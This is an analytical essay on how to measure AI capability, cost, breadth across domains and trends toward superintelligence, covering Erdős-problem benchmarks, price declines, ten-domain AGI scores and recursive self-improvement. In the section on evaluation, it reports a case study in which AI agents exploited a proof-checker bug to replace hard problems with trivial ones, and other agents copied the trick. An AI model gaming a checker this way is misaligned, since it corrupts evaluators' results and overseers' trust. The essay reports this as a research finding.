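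Whether Astra is cheaper than a person could depend on how we measure the human cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices.

### Erdős problems with a budget

AI companies have announced solutions to several of the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős posed, but have said little about how many attempts they made or how much they spent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to fix this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

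Of the first five models that Epoch tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, at a cost of $218 for one and $247 for the other. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since the models also have to translate each argument into Lean. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

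Even this careful test went over its budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. They recalculated the costs and removed one solution, which had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display, which showed about $140 left when Astra had already spent $300.

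Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failed attempts, so counting only the successful ones would greatly understate the cost of solving a problem. In the official run, Astra solved two problems for about $20,000, or about $10,000 each.

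Extra attempts helped with some problems and not with others. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving problem 548, three attempts give it a 70% chance of at least one success. But on 56 other problems it made 172 attempts in total and solved none. So we can't use a model's average success rate to calculate its score with ten attempts, because that assumes it has the same chance of solving every problem. We also can't plot solutions against spending from Epoch's extra attempts, because they weren't systematic.

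Giving a model even two attempts can change its score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of a set of very hard problems in each of two runs, but they weren't all the same problems. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives a score of 17%.

A model's score can also depend on when it is tested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may be trained on these solutions. Epoch proposes to leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but it will tend to remove the easier problems, so scores on the shrinking set won't be comparable with the original 3%.

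### How fast is the price of a capability falling?

If the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly, tasks that now take a huge budget will soon be routine. Estimates of how quickly it falls differ greatly, partly because they measure the price of different things.

The simplest measure is the price per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that it fell from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold drop, or about 3.9-fold a year. The newer model is also far more capable, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability must have fallen faster. But newer models often use many more tokens. If tokens become four times cheaper and a model uses eight times as many, each answer costs twice as much.

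Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the price of running a whole benchmark at a given score. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, they find these yearly falls:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 |

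The last interval includes a price rise. Earlier work by Epoch found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting tokens, studying a later period and including many more models. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of a factor of 13 a year, averaged over benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and science.

Prices also depend on competition and hardware. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at downloadable models, which have thin profit margins because many companies can sell access to them. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware got 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43 and leaves 3.2 for algorithms. Across all downloadable models, the price fell by a factor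 of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain, so the 3.2 figure does not describe the typical model.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds too little evidence to say whether the price of completing a task, adjusted for quality, rose or fell. It calculates this price from posted prices and the number of tokens each model uses on a fixed set of tests. The result isn't strong evidence against falling prices. The token counts date from July and August 2026, but the study also applies them to earlier months, which affects 66% of the observations. It has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their quality. So I would trust the finding that prices fell on science and mathematics questions up to late 2025, but I wouldn't assume they also fell for long tasks that use tools, where the data are much poorer.

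The cost of reaching a given score is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold because each new record takes far more computation than the last.

Genewein and colleagues project future costs from improvements in hardware and algorithms alone, and assume that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls by a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Observed prices have fallen faster than this, but the estimate for algorithms comes from less than two years of data, and the projection extends it over ten. If the cost halved each year instead, the same work would still cost about $1 million after ten years.

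### What to report with a score

A capability score should come with the model, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the date. The following example gives these details for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Harness | Budget | Attempts | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard, maximum effort | $26,098 spent | not stated | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, high effort | $18,817 spent | not stated | September 2026 | 99.9% |
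| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch's Lean agent | $300 and 72 hours per problem | 1 per problem | September 2026 | 2 of 68 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | several versions of the agent | over $220,000 in total | varied, up to 6 per problem | September 2026 | 5 of 68 |

The model entry should include the version and reasoning setting, and the budget should cover failed attempts. Giving the budget in tokens as well as dollars helps, because $300 will buy more computation in 2028 than it does now. To find out whether the models themselves have improved, a researcher should rerun an old model with the new budget and harness and measure how much of the gain the old model also achieves.

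## Tracking breadth and capability together

A progress chart may not show whether progress is broad or narrow, even if every model on it has the same harness and budget. To show breadth, evaluators have to test every model in the same set of domains and put the domains on a common scale. They then need to plot at least the average score, the score in the weakest domain, and the spread between domains.

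Suppose a system scores 40 in each of five domains, and its developer could release either of two successors.

| | Original | Narrow successor | Broad successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 90, 90, 40, 40, 40 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 |
| Mean | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Minimum | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 24 | 0 |

A chart of the mean would show the same progress for both successors. A one-point gain in any domain raises the mean by 0.2. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the scores, rises more when the gain is in a weak domain. For the narrow successor, one more point raises the geometric mean by 0.28 in a domain at 40 and by 0.12 in a domain at 90.

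The minimum is the right measure to track if a definition requires a system to pass in every domain, as definitions of superintelligence nearly do. But it can miss progress. The narrow successor scores 40 in three domains, so improving only two of them would leave the minimum unchanged. The standard deviation is useful only alongside the mean, because it is zero for both the original system and the broad successor. It would also fall if the developer made the narrow successor worse in its two best domains.

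Summarizing scores with a geometric mean requires a scale with a true zero, which scales like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) don't have. Adding 100 to every score in the example would change nothing about the systems, but the geometric means would become 158 and 160, and the narrow successor's disadvantage would almost disappear. The same shift wouldn't affect differences between the systems in mean, minimum or standard deviation.

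Measurement noise makes a system look less even across domains than it is. If a system's true score is 60 in each of ten domains and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, its lowest measured score will be about 52 on average. A later test with more items would raise that lowest score even if the system hadn't changed.

### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. It divides these abilities into ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

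| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

With each domain rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the mean score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5, while the standard deviation across domains rose slightly, from 27 to 31. The minimum stayed at zero because neither model could store new experiences from one conversation to the next. So GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4 on this test, but its scores are no more even across domains.

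GPT-5 covers more kinds of task than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one. Hendrycks and colleagues also score 47 narrower abilities, such as geometry and speech recognition. GPT-4 scored zero on 32 of these and GPT-5 on 18.

The narrower abilities also show why researchers have to fix the domains in advance. GPT-5 scores 4 points for vision, with partial marks for perceiving and generating images and zeros for visual reasoning and searching a complex scene. Splitting a domain into narrower abilities can lower the lowest domain score but never raise it, so if a chart's domains became finer over time, a weakness that was there from the start could appear to grow.

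Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory. They recommend reporting the whole profile. They also point out that developers work around weaknesses, for example by giving a model that lacks long-term memory a very long text to consult. A forecaster should therefore test the model both alone and with its usual tools, since an ability the model lacks may matter less in the finished product.

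In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the ordinary mean lets high scores in some domains make up for missing abilities in others. Fourati replaces it with the generalised mean, which the 2025 study of 18 difficulty scales used to predict success on single items. The generalised mean equals the ordinary mean when its exponent p is 1 and the geometric mean when p is 0, and it approaches the lowest domain score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

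These scores depend on how the formula handles zeros. The geometric mean of GPT-5's profile is strictly 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. Fourati reports 16 after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. That number was not measured, and using 1% instead would have given a score of about 39.

Fourati supports the score of 24 by noting that it is closer than the ordinary mean to GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit. Reporting the lowest domain score and the number of domains at zero would express the same concern without a formula.

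The ten-domain table covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and two models can't establish a trend. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from that table, more than a year after GPT-5's release.

The score's ceiling would also distort a longer series. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so later models' work on open Erdős problems can't raise the score. Once several domains reach the ceiling, the spread will shrink as the other scores rise, even if the real differences in ability are growing.

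### Six Gemini models on the same tests

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) report a longer series in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic parts of a standard adult IQ test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 99.9% of people on verbal comprehension but better than only 10% on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles and patterns. All the other models scored below the first percentile on perceptual reasoning.

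Several models reached the top of the human scale on working memory, so the researchers built harder tests. The human test uses sequences of at most eight or nine digits or letters, while the new tests use sequences of up to 1,600. The researchers gave 428 items in nine subtests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro.

Every later model did better overall than 1.5 Flash. The odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times as high for 1.5 Pro, 10 times as high for 2.5 Pro and over 50 times as high for 3.1 Pro. But these figures can't show whether the gains were even across subtests, because the statistical model behind them lets each subtest have its own starting level but assumes the same improvement in log-odds on all of them.

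Scores on the separate subtests improved unevenly. Two subtests used the same 39 algebra problems about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. The models came close to mastering the written version but improved more slowly on the picture version. They made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image. OpenAI's models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, showed a similar pattern on the visual subtests.

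This comparison is stronger than most because the two versions of the algebra test use the same mathematics. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture limits them, though they also mention a shortage of visual training data. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, and a shortage of data would be easier to fix. The series also alternates between Google's smaller Flash models and its larger Pro models, so some of the differences between successive models reflect size as well as generation.

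### Time horizons outside software

Capability in different domains can also be compared on a scale of human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates 50% time horizons from existing benchmarks and adds data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
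| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

The computer-use results end in March 2025, so the levels are well out of date. The growth rates are more useful for thinking about breadth. Suppose one domain has a horizon of 100 minutes and another has 2 minutes, and both double every four months. After two years, the horizons are 6,400 and 128 minutes. The gap has grown from 98 minutes to more than 6,000, but the first horizon is still 50 times the second.

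Whether this counts as growing unevenness depends on the scale. If we measure capability in doublings, which seems more sensible for time horizons, the gap stays at 5.6 doublings. The weaker domain then reaches every level just under two years after the stronger one, which is about the delay that METR reports for computer use. On this evidence, computer use trailed software by a steady margin.

Driving was falling further behind. With a doubling time of 20 months, it gains 0.6 doublings a year, while a domain that doubles every four months gains 3. The ratio between them would grow about fivefold each year. Driving is the only physical task in the comparison, so we can't infer from it how fast robots are improving at laundry or construction.

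These estimates are rough. For computer use, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Even in software, where the data are much better, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. So a twofold difference between domains could be noise, but a 50-fold difference is probably real.

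Time doesn't measure difficulty well in every domain. Models do almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so METR couldn't estimate a meaningful horizon for video. A chart that used only time horizons would have to leave out such domains, so it would cover less than it appeared to.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes progress look broader than it is. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and grade, and therefore easy to train on. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test. It also studied almost no domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate. On its current page about time horizons, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of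 magnitude.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

A system can also be uneven within a domain, solving hard tasks but failing easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this in 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released from 2020 to 2023, including two versions of GPT-4. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated each item's difficulty by the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it, and tried 15 wordings for each kind of task.

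Larger and newer models solved more items, and all models did worse as difficulty rose. But GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

The agent characteristic curve shows why a constant error rate on easy tasks lowers generality more as capability grows. If one model solves 90% of items up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, and its successor solves 90% up to difficulty 8 and none beyond, then by the earlier formulas capability doubles from 3.6 to 7.2, but the spread S also doubles, from 1.2 to 2.4. On a scale that ends at 10, normalised generality falls from 0.94 to 0.71. The successor does at least as well at every difficulty, but it is less general because its mistakes are spread over a wider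 range of tasks that it can usually do.

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from questions a model avoided. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model gets 50 right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The newer model is more accurate, but it gives users almost three times as many false answers. The real models changed in this direction as developers trained them to follow instructions and avoid fewer questions. People who checked the answers often missed the errors, and the only easy items they could check dependably were additions and anagrams.

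The study excluded models that use tools or reason at length before answering, so it doesn't describe today's leading systems. Later evidence on those systems is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that are easy for people, including well-known puzzles changed to make the solution trivial. The models failed consistently, sometimes on problems that needed the same logic as others they could solve.

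*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) studied models small enough to run on a user's own machine, and found something closer to the steady decline in success with difficulty that a general system should show. On chat requests, the 2025 models succeeded 98% to 99% of the time at the three easiest levels and 92.6% of the time at the fourth. They still solved almost none of the hardest reasoning problems. In 2023, such models had succeeded on only 29% of chat requests overall.

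These two results can both be right. The altered puzzles are designed to find cases where a familiar pattern misleads a model, and such cases may be rare in ordinary requests. For a user who asks ordinary questions, models are now much less likely to fail on easy tasks than they were. But someone who needs a guarantee, or who faces an opponent looking for weak points, can't rely on an average of 98%.

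In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), more inference compute changed which exam questions models solved as well as how many. The questions had error rates from a nationwide group of human test takers. Extra reasoning let models solve some of the hardest questions, but in other cases they overthought and did worse. A chart of breadth should therefore show each profile at more than one inference budget.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested whether agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, behave consistently, cope with small changes and fail predictably. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This is perhaps the best recent evidence that capability can grow faster than reliability, though consistency across repeated runs is different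 from success on easy tasks.

### Is generality rising?

Generality is rising, if it means the number of kinds of task a system can do at all. For example, the original version of GPT-4 couldn't process images or sound, but GPT-5 can process both to some extent.

If breadth means evenness across domains, the evidence suggests little or no improvement. The two ten-domain profiles are about equally uneven, the Gemini models gained far more in language than in some visual tasks, and performance improved much more slowly in driving than in software. Krakauer found a weaker common factor among models released from September 2024, which would also fit growing specialisation, but that result rests on only four models.

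Performance on easy and hard tasks didn't clearly become more even up to GPT-4. Later studies used different items and models, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

No long series appears to track breadth and capability together across many generations of models, using the same domains, fixed budgets and a scale without a low ceiling. Without one, a claim that generality is rising as fast as capability is a guess. The Gemini tests come closest to such a series, with nine subtests and six models. Extending them to older models would take little work as long as developers keep those models available, since the tests already exist and run automatically.

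### Whether people are the right standard

A model is "uneven" only relative to a standard, and the standard is usually human. The ten-domain score gives a well-educated adult 100 in every domain, so that adult is even by definition. If we instead set GPT-5's ability to 100 in every domain where it has any, people would look uneven, with enormous strengths in some domains and weaknesses in others. For example, a person would look severely impaired on the memory test with sequences of 1,600 characters.

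The domains also come from human psychology. Psychologists grouped abilities together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and machines' abilities may not group in the same way. Using an established theory stops AI researchers from choosing domains to suit their conclusions. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the scores, and that these choices can change the verdict.

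Many forecasts, however, are about human work. An employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper needs a system that can do the whole job, including the parts that people find too easy to mention. Forgetting yesterday's instructions is a serious fault in that job, even if it is normal for a language model. Superintelligence is also defined by comparison with people.

I find this reply convincing for forecasts about jobs, but it doesn't justify the ten equal weights. Bookkeeping, for example, depends heavily on arithmetic and memory and hardly at all on musical rhythm. Someone forecasting automation would do better to use occupations or work tasks as the domains and weight them by the hours people spend on them. Even then, the weakest domain may not hold automation back for long if employers can reorganise the work so that a person does the few tasks the machine can't.

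The objection is stronger when researchers draw conclusions about machines themselves. A low score on a human visual test shows that a model can't do that test, but not that it lacks a component every intelligent system must have, or that its other abilities will stop improving until it acquires one.

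## What the trends imply for superintelligence

A rising capability trend implies superintelligence only if the trend continues, the scale includes a level that means "superhuman", and every required domain reaches that level. People who extrapolate the trend usually defend only the first premise, although the other two are harder to defend.

### Whether the trend can continue

Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might keep growing tenfold a year, without major obstacles, until at least the end of the decade. They also think current methods could reach their limits by then.

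Growth in spending is the part of this trend most likely to stop. If spending kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $10 billion on hardware now would have to spend about $95 trillion ten years from now, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips and better algorithms could still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or by about 3 million over a decade instead of 10 billion.

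Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and scaling up is only one of them. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up another.

- Scaling means more compute, larger models and more data. It is the only route with past data to which forecasters can fit a curve.
- A paradigm shift would replace today's architectures or training methods. It is most likely to come when the current methods stop improving, and nobody can predict what it would bring.
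- Groups of AGIs could organise themselves like companies or markets and solve problems that no single one could.
- In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It can do this by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing training data for its successors, or by dividing work among specialised agents and reinvesting the savings.

Running more copies of one system might be enough for superintelligence in some domains, but if every copy fails at the same task, a million copies may fail at it too. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together.

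They also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, and something that might counter each one.

| Friction | Possible effect | Possible counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run out | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks | The current approach can't reach AGI | Extensions or new methods |
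| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Testers can't measure or reward superhuman work | AI systems that help with testing |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation hold developers back | Competition between companies and countries |

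Genewein and colleagues suspect that the growing difficulty of research will slow progress only slightly. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. However, this argument covers only the thinking part of research, and the AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

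The evaluation problem already occurs in practice. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick, though some tried to report it. Training that rewarded such proofs would make agents better at exploiting the checker rather than at mathematics.

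### Linear or exponential capability

Even if effective compute grows tenfold every year, capability could grow in very different ways, depending on how much each tenfold increase adds to it.

| Year | Effective compute | Capability rises by 1 per tenfold | Capability doubles per tenfold | Capability is proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
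| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 |

If each new step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has roughly followed this pattern, rising about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

As with time horizons, though, the pattern depends partly on the units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

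Our forecast of when a system will overtake human experts depends on the units we use to measure its strength, although the actual date does not. Suppose a system's strength rose from 2 to 4 last year and experts are at 16. Last year's data fit a yearly doubling and a yearly gain of 2 points equally well, but the system would reach expert level in two years if it keeps doubling and in six if it keeps gaining 2 points.

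### Finding the superhuman level

People and programs can play each other, so the superhuman level on the Elo scale is easy to find. The ECI has no such level. Its scale is fixed by the scores of two AI models, so we can't infer from a forecast that the record will reach 200 what a model with that score could do. Testing human experts on the same benchmarks would help, but it would only show when models beat experts on those benchmarks.

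Time horizons seem more promising because they use human working time. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even a model with an infinite time horizon might not be as intelligent as a person. It compares the time horizon to the average time between failures, which can become infinite after a small improvement. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks goes 100 tasks between failures on average. If it stops failing, that number becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%.

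In the same way, a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the test doesn't measure. Another system could also be far more capable at the same kind of work by solving harder problems or using much less compute.

### Waiting for the slowest domain

The premise about domains can delay the projected arrival of superintelligence by years. In the invented example below, 0 is expert level and each system's ability grows at a steady rate.

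| Domain | Level now | Growth per year | Reaches expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | +1 | 2 | already above it |
| Legal work | −2 | 1 | year 2 |
| Construction | −4 | 0.5 | year 8 |

The mean starts at −1.67 and rises by 1.17 a year, so it passes expert level after about 1.4 years, when construction is still 3.3 units below it. If superintelligence requires all three domains to be above expert level, the date based on the mean is more than six years too early. The true date may be even later, because superintelligence requires more than expert level.

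But the example treats the domains as independent, and AI research could speed up progress in the others. AI research reaches +5 in year 2, when construction is at −3. If this doubles construction's growth to 1 unit a year from then on, construction reaches expert level in year 5 instead of year 8.

| Change in construction's growth from year 2 | Reaches expert level |
|---|---|
| No change | year 8 |
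| Doubles for one year, then returns to normal | year 7 |
| Doubles permanently | year 5 |
| Becomes four times as fast | year 3.5 |
| Becomes ten times as fast | year 2.6 |

If the multiplier is ten, the slow domain hardly matters and the forecaster can concentrate on AI research, but if there is no multiplier, progress in AI research is almost no help in predicting the date. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how large this multiplier would be, how long it would last and which domains it would affect.

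### Would superhuman AI research close the other gaps?

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for a large multiplier in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, quantifies this idea. A leading AI company has a few hundred researchers and engineers, and automation could give it the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many. If this larger workforce compressed ten years of algorithmic progress into one, effective compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in that year. At 15 ECI points per order of magnitude, that is a rise of at least 75 points, about twice the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable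 5.

Better algorithms could help with law or construction by letting a model learn more from the same data. AI researchers could also build simulators in which models practise. Where a good simulator exists, a developer can use compute to generate training data.

Sceptics reply that more thinking won't speed up some domains. A construction robot has to wait for concrete to set, and a biologist for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They also discuss the hypothesis that today's models can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on a huge amount of text containing only pre-Newtonian science would probably not work out general relativity. Nobody has tested this at scale, but if the hypothesis is right, AI systems would have to discover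 new concepts through contact with the physical world, which would limit them to the speed of experiments.

AI research has similar limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A company that gained a million AI researchers but no more chips might just have a long queue of experiments. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that the more agents a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is repetition.

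Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI research can keep accelerating even if only narrow capabilities improve. Models might therefore become superhuman at optimising code, and perhaps at other tasks that a program can check, without improving any faster at tasks that are hard to check. Progress on the easy-to-check tasks could eventually help with the others, but this isn't guaranteed.

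So the size of the multiplier depends on why models lag in a domain. If they are bad at legal work because they need too many examples, better algorithms address the problem directly, but if they are bad at construction because nobody has recorded the right data and each trial takes months, a faster AI researcher helps much less. Both kinds of domain probably exist, so a single multiplier is unlikely to fit every domain.

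### How strong is the feedback loop?

The case for a large multiplier also assumes that AI research can accelerate itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their model, this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

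The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on the ECI and use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points. The product of the return to research, this effect, and the effect of capability on research productivity exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

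Their rough estimate of the actual figure, based on how much AI speeds up engineers, is 9%. The product is then about 0.6. A 1% increase in research effort leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, so the increases shrink and add up to about 2.4% in total. The loop speeds up progress but can't keep accelerating it without outside help.

This conclusion is fragile, because the threshold moves a lot when we change one input at a time.

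| Assumption | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Published calibration | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% |
| Tenfold compute adds 9 ECI points, not 15 | 26% |

The tenfold rate, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would put the threshold below 9%, which would mean AI is already in a self-sustaining acceleration. The figure of 9 ECI points, from Meta's older model families, would put the threshold much further away. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

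The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. With the estimate of 9%, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

A different method in Cunningham and colleagues' work can produce a gap as large as Naam's. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI models by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which represents the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same model. If the share is 10%, an extra ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold for the loop. Even with a factor of 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budget on running models to reach that threshold.

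Outsiders don't know the real share, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate from early 2026 could already be out of date.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Each improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and the effects shrink if it is below 1. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It can pass 1 without AI reaching any particular level of capability. In the simplest version of the model, faster research alone doesn't raise the number, so rapid progress isn't proof of a self-amplifying loop.

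### Evidence from AI companies

AI systems help with AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models in 2024 could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and fifteen months later models reached the top of the test. But reproducing a paper with its code and data is much easier than deciding what to study.

Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a factor of about 4. Anthropic has also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because a model can write many lines that a person would have left out.

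METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

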